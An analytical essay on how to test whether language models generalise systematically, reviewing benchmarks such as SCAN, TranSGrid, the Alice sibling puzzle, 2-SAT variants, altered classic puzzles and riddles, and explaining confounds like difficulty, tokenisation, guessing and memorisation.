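Other failures are less damaging to the claim. The model could learn a word meaning "repeat" for any number of repetitions from two to eight, the range covered in training, but not for one or nine. Lake and Baroni had already written that their method would not generalize to kinds of task outside the training range. A further result is harder to excuse. Goodale and Mascarenhas trained their own models without functions of length four but with shorter and longer ones, and these models could not reliably learn to repeat something four times.

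Lake and Baroni do not seem to have published a reply. In correspondence, Lake suggested shuffling the examples, in case their original order had caused the errors. Shuffling them raised accuracy on the command with blue and yellow from 46% to 64%. Goodale and Mascarenhas count this as another sign of fragility, since the order of the examples should not matter either.

The comparison with people is incomplete because nobody has given them the new commands. They made mistakes on the original ones and might well find some of the new ones difficult, but it would be surprising if their success depended on whether a word meant yellow or green. The method clearly makes a network much more systematic than ordinary training does. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* supports this with a proper recombination grid, where a similarly trained network did well on withheld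 pairings of colours and animals. But the perfect score in 2023 came from ten commands, too few to reveal the gaps.

### Combining skills in new structures

More recent benchmarks mostly test models on new structures. In *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use coloured shapes on a ten-by-ten grid. In one puzzle, an object's shape may signal that it rotates, its colour that it moves right, and the presence of a neighbouring object that it grows to the left. The model sees six examples of single changes and six of pairs, then has to apply all three changes at once. The signals mean something different in each puzzle, so the model has to work them out from the examples.

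A network with 5.7 million parameters, trained with Lake and Baroni's method, clearly beat o3-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It did about as well as the 8-billion-parameter winner of the 2024 ARC Prize, a competition with similar puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues kept the combinations of changes used in the test out of the small network's training data. However, the small network was trained on almost 83,000 puzzles in the test's format, while the general-purpose models first encountered that format in the prompt, and o3-mini ran at its low reasoning setting. The result shows that training can teach this kind of combination. It is weaker evidence about whether the larger models lack the ability, since they may have struggled with grids written out as numbers.

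In TranSGrid, which Qi and colleagues published in September 2026, the model sees two six-by-six boards of digits and has to plan a series of actions, such as shifting a row or rotating a block of four cells, that turns one board into the other. Any series that works counts as correct. Qi and colleagues trained seven small networks on 30 million problems with solutions of up to nine actions. They then compared the networks' performance on new problems generated in the same way and on problems built from actions that partly cancel each other, such as five actions that together only swap two digits. These are the results for the largest network, which has 88 million parameters.

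| Problems | First answer | Best of eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out problems like those in training | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| TranSGrid | 55.3% | 61.6% |
| TranSGrid, hardest third | 15.8% | 21.3% |
| Actions kept to separate parts of the board | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| All actions but the last supplied | 65.3% | 78.4% |

The length of the solutions does not explain the drop. Some test problems had reference solutions of up to twelve actions, but the gap also appeared for solutions of nine actions or fewer. When the actions no longer interfered with each other, performance returned to the level of the held-out problems. Qi and colleagues report the same recovery for the version that supplies all actions but the last, but this is true only for the best of eight answers. With a single answer, that version recovered 10 of the 24 points.

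The drop from 79.6% to 55.3% therefore comes mostly from interactions between actions. It is unclear how much of the drop is due to the novelty of those interactions. When actions cancel out, the boards contain fewer clues about what happened, which would make the problem harder for any solver, even one that had mastered every action. The networks were also tiny and wrote no intermediate reasoning, so the figures cannot be carried over to reasoning models.

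Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, tested whether a language model able to write out its reasoning could combine skills it had learned separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each of two mathematical skills by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and then gave it problems that required both. Training often improved the separate skills a great deal, but accuracy on the combined problems typically rose by less than 6 percentage points. For some closely related pairs of skills, it rose by 7.5 to 15 points.

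Sun and colleagues conclude that the model struggled to integrate what it had learned. They may be right, but the control tasks allow other explanations. One pair combined a skill on which the model's success rate reached 69% after training with another on which it rose only from 6% to 16%. If a problem requires both skills, and success on one is independent of success on the other, even a model that combines them perfectly should solve only about 11% of problems (0.69 × 0.16).

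Some of the combined problems also seem to require more than the two skills. One example pairs finding the highest common factor of two whole numbers with finding the real roots of a polynomial. The test problem asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so someone who listed the real roots of both polynomials and looked for shared ones would find none.

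Sun and colleagues did not give the combination test to the stronger models in the study, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. They gave these models increasingly complex problems of a single type, which tests productivity, and accuracy fell from near 100% towards zero. A missing method does not explain all of this decline. In a summary of *OMEGA* (2025), Dziri reports that about 38% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses had contained the right answer before the model abandoned it. I-RAVEN-X, a benchmark of pattern puzzles, also mainly tests productivity, since it lengthens the rows of each pattern and widens the range of values in them.

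### When the training data are unknown

In the SCAN and CFQ experiments, researchers knew exactly what data their networks were trained on. When a model's training set is unpublished, outsiders cannot calculate how far a test diverges from it. If the model was trained on much of the web, its training data certainly includes the SCAN command "jump twice".

Newly generated problems are unlikely to repeat earlier ones exactly, but they can still consist of familiar combinations. When Lake and Baroni trained a network on a random 2% of SCAN's commands, every test command without "and" or "after" had also occurred in training, about eight times on average. The test items were new only in how they joined these simpler commands.

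Inventing the meanings of words gives a stronger guarantee. If the prompt says that "dax" means red and "fep" means three times, and the tester chose these meanings at random, the model cannot have memorised the answer to "dax fep". Its training may still have included the same combination of operations under other names, as in the 179 validation languages that Woydt and colleagues identified. In that case, success shows that the model can apply a known pattern to new symbols, which is a real ability but differs from combining operations for the first time.

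Failures are easier to interpret than successes. Suppose a model passes the control tasks and always solves "run twice and jump", but keeps failing on "walk twice and jump". This is unsystematic whether or not "walk twice" was in its training data, and even stranger if it was. A tester who doesn't know the training data can therefore still find gaps in a model's abilities and report the range of combinations it handles, but cannot say that those combinations were absent from its training data.

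To make that claim, researchers need a model whose data they can search, such as Olmo 3, or one they have trained themselves.

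## Keeping the versions equally difficult

A model may use the same rule on two versions of a task and still score lower on one because that version is harder. Psychologists encountered this problem in the 1970s, when they found that people took much longer to solve some puzzles than other, logically identical ones.

### Monsters and globes

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a set of discs of different sizes. The player moves one disc at a time from the top of one peg to another, and may never put a disc on a smaller one. John Hayes and Herbert Simon rewrote the three-disc puzzle as stories about three monsters and three globes. In "Monster Move", the monsters pass the globes to each other. In "Monster Change", each monster keeps its globe but changes the globe's size.

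| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| Disc | Globe | Monster with its globe |
| Peg | Monster | Size of globe |
| Only the top disc on a peg can move | If a monster holds two globes, it can pass on only the larger | If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster's globe can change |
| A disc can't go on a smaller disc | A globe can't go to a monster holding a larger globe | A globe can't change to the size of a larger monster's globe |

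Each position in one puzzle corresponds to a position in the others, with the same moves available. Yet *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) reports that people took about twice as long on Monster Change as on Monster Move. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) tried a wider range of versions and found difficulty ratios of up to 16 to 1 between the hardest and the easiest. The easiest was the original puzzle, with pegs and discs.

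They attributed the difference in difficulty to memory load. To check a move in Monster Move, the solver compares the sizes of two globes. People did this more slowly when two monsters held the globes than when one monster held both, because they had to remember one size while looking at the other. In Monster Change, they also had to imagine the globe's new size before comparing it.

The extra time per move was too short to explain such large differences in total time. But people who were still struggling to remember the rules couldn't plan even two moves ahead. They spent most of the session making moves that left them as far from the goal as when they started. Once practice had made the rules easy to remember, they finished in about a minute, at much the same speed in every version.

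People therefore took longer to start using the method on the harder versions, but they could learn and apply it. A tester who had stopped everyone after a few minutes might have recorded success on Monster Move and failure on Monster Change, and wrongly concluded that people could follow only one set of rules. Limiting the length of a model's answer can lead to the same mistake.

People also don't transfer a solution to an isomorphic problem immediately. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people who had practised a Move problem showed no benefit on their first attempt at a Change problem, but a benefit appeared gradually and was clear by the third attempt.

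### Seven sources of unequal difficulty

At least seven differences between versions can make one of them harder. Each has a control.

| Difference | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Size of numbers | 23 + 14 becomes 487 + 356 | Match the digits and the carrying, or let the model use a calculator |
| Length | A story replaces a short list of facts | Match the number of words, and leave enough room for the answer |
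| Order of statements | Connected facts end up far apart | Use the same orders in every version |
| Tokenisation | The model reads one name as a single chunk and another as five | Choose replacements with the same number of tokens |
| Familiarity of content | A believable conclusion becomes an unbelievable one | Use neutral content, or balance believable and unbelievable answers |
| Memory load | The solver must keep more facts in mind at once | Match the number of facts that each step requires |
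| Chance of guessing | "Yes" is the answer more often in one version | Balance the answers, or ask for a solution that a program can check |

A tester can easily match two versions on one feature and miss a related one. For example, 27 + 18 has the same number of digits as 23 + 14 but requires carrying. Larger numbers explained part of the drop on GSM-Symbolic. The human trial in LINGOLY-TOO suggested that strange spelling makes a puzzle harder even for people who know nothing about the language.

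If a feature can't be the same in every version, the tester can cross it with the other features. For example, if some names have to be longer than others, the tester can use the long names and the short names with the same numbers and orders of facts. Any average difference between the two groups must then come from the names.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

One way to reduce these problems is to make the task so easy that small differences hardly matter. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses four versions of a puzzle called Alice in Wonderland. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the solver has to say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also one of her brother's sisters.

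| Version | Facts | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice has 3 brothers and she also has 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | Alice has 2 sisters and she also has 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | Alice has 4 sisters and she also has 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | Alice has 4 brothers and she also has 1 sister | 2 |

Each model attempted each version at least 30 times with every type of prompt, and 60 times in some experiments. The June 2023 release of GPT-4 almost always failed version 3 and almost always solved version 4, whether the prompt asked for the answer alone or told the model to think carefully and check its work. With 60 attempts at each version, chance can't explain such a difference.

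Across the four versions, GPT-4o averaged 59% correct, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most of the other conventional models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored well below 40%, and some never gave a correct answer.

The researchers then wrote three control tasks with the same kind of opening but easier questions:

- "How many brothers does Alice's sister have?" The answer is N, which the text states.
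- "How many siblings does Alice have?" The answer is N + M.
- "How many girls are there in total?" The answer is M + 1, as in the main task.

Even models that had scored near zero on the main task did well on all three controls, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared. The question about girls is the most informative control. Its third version has the same opening sentence and answer (5) as version 3 above, so trouble reading that sentence or adding one to four can't explain why models failed the main task.

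However, the control doesn't test whether a model can count Alice among her brother's sisters, a step the main question requires. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models failed to recognise the versions' shared structure. The results are consistent with that, but they would also be consistent with a model that has trouble with this one step and does it correctly only in some wordings.

We can't tell from the four versions which wordings those are. The paper describes them as differing only in their numbers, but versions 1 and 4 mention the brothers first, while versions 2 and 3 mention the sisters first. GPT-4 does best on version 4, which ends with the number of sisters, so a model that adds one to the last number gets it right. The same shortcut gives 2 instead of 5 in version 3, where GPT-4 does worst. Using each of the four pairs of numbers in both orders would give eight versions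 and separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of the order. The question about girls doesn't help, since it always mentions the sisters first.

If performance depended on which siblings are mentioned first, that would still be a failure of systematicity, because a solver who understands such a short puzzle should do equally well with either order. But it would be a narrower failure than not recognising the same problem when the numbers change.

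### Reasoning models and a published puzzle

The puzzle had been public since May 2024, so the researchers tested newer reasoning models on related puzzles that were less widely known. In one of these, Alice has male and female friends instead of brothers and sisters, and all the people mentioned are friends with each other and with nobody else. The model must say how many female friends a male friend of Alice has, and the answer is again M + 1. The table compares average scores across versions of this puzzle with scores on MATH-500, a set of much harder competition problems.

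| Model (early 2025 or earlier) | MATH-500 | Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

Reasoning models did much better than conventional ones, but the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and most of the others still varied strongly from one version to the next. The scores of o1-preview and o3-mini varied only a little and averaged above 70% over the friends puzzle and two harder related puzzles. Nezhurina and colleagues couldn't rule out contamination for these two models, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data. R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B almost never succeeded, so its scores also varied little. Testers should therefore look at the average as well as the differences between versions.

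Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the puzzle. It solved all four original versions almost every time, and also a version with Bob in Alice's place. It did badly on a related puzzle that was not yet public. In one version, Alice and Bob are siblings, Alice has 3 sisters, Bob has 6 brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. (The answer is 7.)

To test whether exposure to the original could produce this pattern, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored close to zero. The training data mixed general instructions with examples generated from the original template, including the four test versions. The model then solved most of the original versions and the Bob versions nearly every time, but still did badly on the puzzle with both Alice and Bob.

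Training on a template can therefore even out the scores within a family without teaching a method that works on closely related puzzles. It's less clear that this happened to Claude, because the unpublished puzzle spreads its facts over two people, which could make it harder even for a model that had never seen either puzzle.

Even puzzles this short need their answers checked carefully. The paper's appendix lists two extra versions of the puzzle with both siblings, where the printed question is about sisters but the listed answer is the number of brothers. If this is more than a misprint, the scoring marked correct answers as wrong.

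### Setting the difficulty exactly

Four hand-written versions leave a lot to the tester's judgement. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, used a kind of problem whose structure a program can control, called 2-SAT. Each statement (or clause) offers two possibilities, at least one of which must be true, and the solver has to decide whether all the statements can be true together. Here is a small example in which everyone is on either the Blue or the Red team:

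- Ana is on Blue or Ben is on Red.
- Ben is on Blue or Ana is on Blue.
- Ana is on Red or Cho is on Red.
- Cho is on Blue or Ana is on Red.

If Ana is on Red, the first statement puts Ben on Red, and the second then puts Ana on Blue. If Ana is on Blue, the third puts Cho on Red, and the fourth then puts Ana on Red. So no assignment of people to teams works. In general, a 2-SAT problem has no solution exactly when, for some person, being on Red implies being on Blue and being on Blue implies being on Red.

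A program can solve a 2-SAT problem in time proportional to the problem's size. In their conference slides, Es-sebbani and colleagues give this as a reason for choosing 2-SAT, since a model's failure can't be due to the enormous search that some logic problems require. The benchmark has five generators, each with its own settings.

| What the generator builds | What the tester can set |
|---|---|
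| An unsolvable loop like the one above | Length of the loop and of its two halves |
| People whose teams depend on a few others | How many people can choose freely |
| A group with only one possible team each, plus others | Size of that group |
| Two groups linked by a single statement | Sizes of the groups and position of the link |
| Two copies of one problem with different names | How the copies alternate in the text |

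The designers did not always predict difficulty correctly. They describe unsolvable loops as hardest when one half is long and the other short. But they explain their results by saying that such loops are easier, because the short half is quick to follow, while two halves of similar length both require long chains of inference. The effect was significant with 75 statements but not consistent across problem sizes.

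### Wording, order and length

The main results cover seven publicly available models with 14 to 120 billion parameters. For most settings, the researchers generated ten problems and wrote each in six fixed wordings. The same statement could be about teams, letters passing between people, guests at a party, lit rooms, locked doors, or plain truth and falsehood. A program can turn each sentence back into its logical form, so the wordings are isomorphic by construction. Scores were similar across all six wordings.

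They also had a language model retell each statement as a short paragraph in a spy, heist or detective story. They then used a language model to identify the two characters in the paragraph and what it implied about each. If this didn't match the original statement, they regenerated the paragraph up to three times, and used a fixed sentence if it still didn't match. About 95% of the statements passed on the first attempt, and 3.3% ended up as fixed sentences.

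Scores on the stories were about 25 points lower. Es-sebbani and colleagues think the stories made the statements harder to extract, although models could recover the statements when asked to. The stories are also longer. The drop is weak evidence about whether the models can do the logic. If a model misread 1 statement in 100, it would misread at least one in about 40% of problems with 50 statements (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). To separate reading from reasoning, a tester could ask for the list of statements first and score it, then ask for the solution.

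Shuffling the statements doesn't change the logic either, but it significantly affected the results of all four generators in the comparison. It made some problems harder but helped when most people's teams depended on a few others. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that placing related statements side by side had led models to settle on a wrong pattern too early. If a tester uses a single order for the base tasks and a random order for the variants, either set could therefore score higher for reasons unrelated to the new names.

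Length had a large effect: on the unsolvable problems, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy was 91.7% with 5 statements and 40% with 100. To separate length from logical difficulty, the researchers added filler statements about new people, which could always be true and didn't affect the solution. Fillers lowered scores significantly for three generators, but not for the unsolvable loops. For one generator, a small core with fillers was easier than a larger core of the same total length. A tester can use fillers to match lengths, but the fillers are themselves a distraction.

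In another test, the researchers took 50 statements and repeated them with 50 new people. The second half is an isomorphic variant of the first, so a solver who noticed this could reuse the solution. These problems were about as hard for the models as problems with 100 different statements, and the models' written reasoning rarely mentioned the repetition.

### Guessing

A model can easily guess the answer when asked only whether a problem has a solution. Llama-3.3-70B answered "yes" to 88.3% of the unsolvable problems, so its high scores on the solvable ones are very weak evidence that it can tell which problems are solvable. Es-sebbani and colleagues therefore asked for an assignment of people to teams as well, and had a program check it. These are results for solvable problems in which most people's teams depend on a few others.

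| Model | Statements | Said the problem was solvable | Gave a valid solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10 | 100% | 1.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 100% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 50 | 98.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50 | 100% | 8.3% |

GPT-OSS-120B would seem unaffected by the extra statements if we looked only at its verdicts. A false variant gap can also appear when guessing succeeds more often on one version than on another. If a model can't solve a problem and answers "yes" 90% of the time, it will score 90% on versions where "yes" is right and 10% on the others.

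### Tokens

New symbols may be difficult because they are unfamiliar, or only because the model splits each one into several tokens. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the second explanation in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave models short programs in a simplified form of C, with formal rules for what each symbol does, and asked for the final values of the variables. In one condition, they replaced symbols such as "+" and words such as "while" with letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script. This raised the median length of the hand-written programs from 81 to 142 tokens, measured with GPT-4o-mini's tokenizer.

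As a control, they replaced the letters with symbols that GPT-4o-mini reads as single tokens, leaving everything else the same. The table shows the model's accuracy with two formats for the rules.

| Rules and prompt | Ordinary symbols | Rare letters | Single-token symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-step rules, direct answer | 24% | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Small-step rules, written reasoning | 65% | 21.8% | 19.3% |
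| K rules, direct answer | 26% | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| K rules, written reasoning | 78% | 18.1% | 16.9% |

If the number of tokens had caused the drop, accuracy should have recovered with single tokens, but it fell slightly. This is better evidence than the similar test in LINGOLY-TOO provides, because the model tested there did very poorly from the start.

This is still a result for one small model from 2024. The figures for rare letters with written reasoning also don't match the paper's main results, which give 27% for the small-step rules and 38% for the K rules. Something other than the symbols may have differed between the two runs. A single token can also be rare, so the control removes the extra length but not the unfamiliarity.

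### Familiar and believable content

Changing the vocabulary can also change how believable the conclusion is. Take the argument "All cats are animals. Some animals are pets. So some cats are pets." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the pets could all be other animals. Replacing "cats" with "sharks" gives an isomorphic variant that is also invalid, but its conclusion sounds false, which makes the error easier to notice.

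*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) compared people and models on problems like this, on simpler inferences, and on the Wason selection task, in which the solver chooses which cards to turn over to test a rule. Both people and models were more accurate when the content supported the logically correct answer.

A gap between the cat and shark versions shows that belief influences the model's answers, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks the rule, since people show content effects too. To measure that influence, a tester can write equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments and give each kind half believable and half unbelievable conclusions. A solver who judges only by believability will then score 50%. Invented words remove the influence of belief but make the text less familiar.

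### Calibrating a family before use

A tester shouldn't calibrate a family by removing the versions that the tested model fails. The remaining versions would look equally difficult, but the evidence of unsystematic behaviour would be gone. The evidence for equal difficulty has to come from elsewhere:

1. Record the features of each version, including its length in tokens, the size of its numbers, the order of its facts, the number of facts each step requires and its answer. Match these features where possible and cross the rest.
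2. Solve every version with a program. Translate the text back into facts and compare them with the intended ones.
3. Write control tasks that use the same sentences, names and orders as the main task. Each should test a single operation, and together they should cover every step of the solution.
4. Give the versions to people without a tight deadline, and record their time as well as their accuracy. Each person should get only one version, since practice on one can eventually help with another. This tests wording and memory load but not tokenisation, which affects only models.
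5. Try the versions several times each on models that won't be in the final test. Check for refusals and answers that hit the length limit, and adjust the task if nearly every answer is right or nearly every answer is wrong.
6. Decide in advance how large a difference on the controls and in the human trial is acceptable. Then fix the set of versions and keep some of them unpublished.

The 24 versions of Ana's puzzle already balance the answers and the order of the facts. The tester still has to choose names with the same number of tokens and check with a control task that the model understands "Ben is shorter than Ana". The "taller" and "shorter" wordings may not be equally hard, as the experiment with "better" and "worse" suggested, so the tester should measure the effect of new names by comparing only versions that use the same word.

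## Changing the task while keeping its wording

Isomorphic variants test whether a model's answers stay correct when irrelevant details change, but not whether they change when the correct answer does. For example, suppose the base task is "Ana is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Cho. Who is shortest?" A model that always picks the last person named gets this right, and still does when the names change. If the tester changes the second "taller" to "shorter", the correct answer becomes Ben, but the model still answers Cho.

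Such a near-miss variant, with a similar surface but a different structure, tests only the detail it changes. A model that picks the person who is never on the taller side of a comparison would also answer "Ben", so this puzzle can't expose that shortcut. Changing the question to "Who is in the middle?" would expose it.

### The two-by-two design

A new version of a task can keep or change the structure and keep or change the surface, which gives four combinations. In the table, the new surface is a story about shops. A solver that only recalls gives the remembered answer whenever the text looks familiar, and it has no other method. The last column describes a solver that recalls when it can and reasons when it can't.

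| Structure | Surface | Version | Follows the rule | Only recalls | Recalls first, then reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Similar | Ana is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Cho. Who is shortest? | Cho | Cho | Cho |
| Same | Different | The bakery opened before the bank, the bank opened before the café. Which opened last? | café | nothing to recall | café |
| Different | Similar | Ana is taller than Ben, Ben is shorter than Cho. Who is shortest? | Ben | Cho (wrong) | Cho (wrong) |
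| Different | Different | The bakery opened before the bank, the bank opened after the café. Which opened last? | bank | nothing to recall | bank |

A solver that follows the rule and one that recalls first and then reasons both get isomorphic variants right, so only the near-miss variant separates them. The reworded near-miss in the bottom row is a control. A model that solves the reworded version but fails the near-miss can do the logic, so the resemblance to the familiar puzzle probably misled it. If the model fails both, the new structure may be too hard for it.

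### Famous puzzles made trivial

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed 97 well-known puzzles just enough to make their answers obvious. These "unpuzzles" are meant to be easier than the originals, so if a model scores lower on them, added difficulty is unlikely to be the reason.

One of the originals describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to decide whether they can all end up the same colour, which would require two of the colours to reach zero together. Each meeting changes the difference between any two colours by 0 or 3, so two of the starting numbers would have to be equal or differ by a multiple of three. None do, so the answer is no. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and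 yellow ones can pair off until every chameleon is maroon.

For 64 of the unpuzzles, Malek and colleagues also had language models write versions with the same logic in a different setting, then checked them and sometimes edited them. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch to the third club whenever fans of two different clubs meet. These are some of the scores.

| Model (2024 to early 2025) | 97 originals | 97 unpuzzles | 64 originals | 64 unpuzzles | 64 reworded unpuzzles |
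|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All ten models tested on the full set did worse on the unpuzzles than on the harder originals. Many wrong answers came with a nearly exact copy of the original puzzle's solution. This happened on 22 of the 97 unpuzzles for o1 and on 40 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A right answer could also contain parts of the original solution. On the chameleon unpuzzle, o1 worked through the remainders after division by three, found that they didn't rule out an all-maroon island, and answered "yes" without showing how the chameleons could all become maroon.

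Every model did better on the reworded unpuzzles than on the unpuzzles themselves, by 5 to 19 points. This is consistent with models recalling a known answer first and reasoning only when nothing looks familiar. However, the way Malek and colleagues selected the items exaggerates the effect. Their instructions were to keep an edit only if large models still got it wrong, which lowers scores on the unpuzzles, and to keep a rewording only if the model that wrote it could solve it, which raises scores on the reworded ones.

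Resemblance also explains only part of the drop for some models. On the 64 puzzles, o1 scored 27 points lower on the unpuzzles than on the originals, and rewording the unpuzzles recovered 9 of those points. Malek and colleagues did not reword the originals, so we can't tell how much of o1's 77% on them came from recall. On the same 64 puzzles, o3 had no drop, and its 5-point gain from rewording amounts to about three puzzles.

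### Riddles without the trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor et al., June 2026) made the same kind of change to riddles and gave them to people as well as models. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is no puzzle.

The researchers wrote 30 such pairs. Nine models answered every item ten times, and 100 adults answered six items each on paper, with no time limit. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of each genuine riddle's words and asked it to continue the text exactly. The last column shows how many riddles each model completed almost word for word.

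| Solver | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles known nearly by heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

The altered riddles were much easier than the genuine ones for people but much harder for the models. In about 91% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there. The more accurately a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version.

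But a model that has memorized a riddle does not always make this mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the same number of riddles, but Gemini solved 86% of the altered ones and Claude only 35%.

Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used a thinking mode, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The scores therefore measure quick answers, and the same models might do much better with room to reason. The researchers had planned to accept only one answer to each item, but after seeing the responses they accepted other valid answers too. For instance, the cowboy who leaves on Monday could still have a horse called Sunday. Under the original scoring, people got 36.7% on the genuine riddles and 77.4% on the altered ones, so the contrast with the models doesn't depend on the change.

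### Standard games with unusual rules

In *HardcoreLogic*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) altered ten logic games, including Sudoku, Minesweeper and the Tower of Hanoi, to make a benchmark of 5,250 unusual puzzles. They tested 21 models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all of them did worse on these puzzles than on 1,389 standard ones.

Much of that drop is weak evidence of recall, because many of the changes make the puzzles harder. In Binario, where the solver fills a grid with zeros and ones, larger grids and fewer clues lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by an estimated 74 points. Minesweeper allows a better comparison. In the standard game, a number shows how many neighbouring cells contain mines. One altered version, an isomorphic variant, replaces the numbers with letters. Another keeps the numbers but uses them to count groups of touching mines, so three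 mines that all touch count as 1 instead of 3.

Liang and colleagues estimate that the letters lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by 0.1 points and that the new rule lowered it by about 30. A conventional solver needed fewer decisions on the puzzles with the new rule than on the standard ones, so the rule did not make the puzzles harder for that solver.

The models may have fallen back on the familiar rule, or they may have struggled with the new one. To count groups, a solver has to check which mines touch each other, which adds a step for every clue. A control task could test this step alone by showing a few mines around one cell and asking how many groups they form. Liang and colleagues classified 50 of GPT-OSS-120B's wrong answers from across the benchmark. The model had misunderstood the puzzle or chosen an unsuitable method in only 9 of them, so most of these errors do not suggest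 a return to the familiar rule.

### Could the model have suspected a misprint?

Someone who sends a model a famous puzzle with one word changed may have made a typo. If so, the answer to the original puzzle is the helpful one, and marking it wrong penalises a sensible guess about what the writer meant.

This objection is stronger for some items than for others. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered simple Chinese problems and brain teasers. In one, two cars drive towards each other from cities 300 km apart, and the question is how long they take to meet. In the altered version they drive away from each other, and the correct answer is that they never meet. Since it's odd to ask when two such cars will meet, a reader could reasonably conclude that the writer had made a mistake.

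Some of the failures on the unpuzzles are much harder to explain as the model treating the change as a misprint. In one unpuzzle, four people and their supplies weigh 290 kg in total, and their boat can carry 300 kg instead of the original 100 kg, so they need only one crossing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that 290 kg was within the limit, but then wrote that they couldn't all go at once and gave a plan with five crossings. One of these carried 170 kg, which the original boat could not have held. The model had evidently applied the new limit and still followed the pattern of the old solution.

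A tester can also use the prompt to address the objection that models may mistake the alterations for misprints. Yan and colleagues told models to follow the literal wording and guaranteed that the problems were correct. This raised the average score across 158 altered problems from about 21% to 26%, compared with about 73% on the originals without the instruction. The best model on the altered problems, o1, improved from 30% to 41%. Suspected misprints therefore seem to explain some of the drop but not most of it, at least for these models, which date from early 2025 or before.

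The instruction's guarantee that a problem is correct may lead a model to assume that the problem has a solution, but 32 of the 158 altered problems have none. The instruction can also make models too literal. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the unaltered problems fell from 82% to 44% when the instruction was included. A tester should therefore use the same instruction with both the originals and the variants.

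The prompts in HardcoreLogic avoid both the ambiguity and the misleading guarantee. They state each new rule explicitly, sometimes warning that the Sudoku zones are not squares, and always let the model answer that the puzzle has no solution. A misprint therefore can't explain failures on these puzzles. But pointing out the change makes the test easier, because the model no longer has to notice it on its own.

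Some altered puzzles are unclear even when read carefully. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The best closed model, o3, scored 59.7% on them. The researchers rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to allow fewer answers. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. They changed the question from how the dog did it to whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. The usual answer, a frozen river, is now clearly wrong.

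A human baseline can show whether ordinary readers accept the altered text as written. People scored 80.5% on the altered riddles, which suggests that they usually do. But Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, and people who don't know the original can't suspect that the altered version is a misprint. The comparison would be fairer if participants learned the original riddles first.

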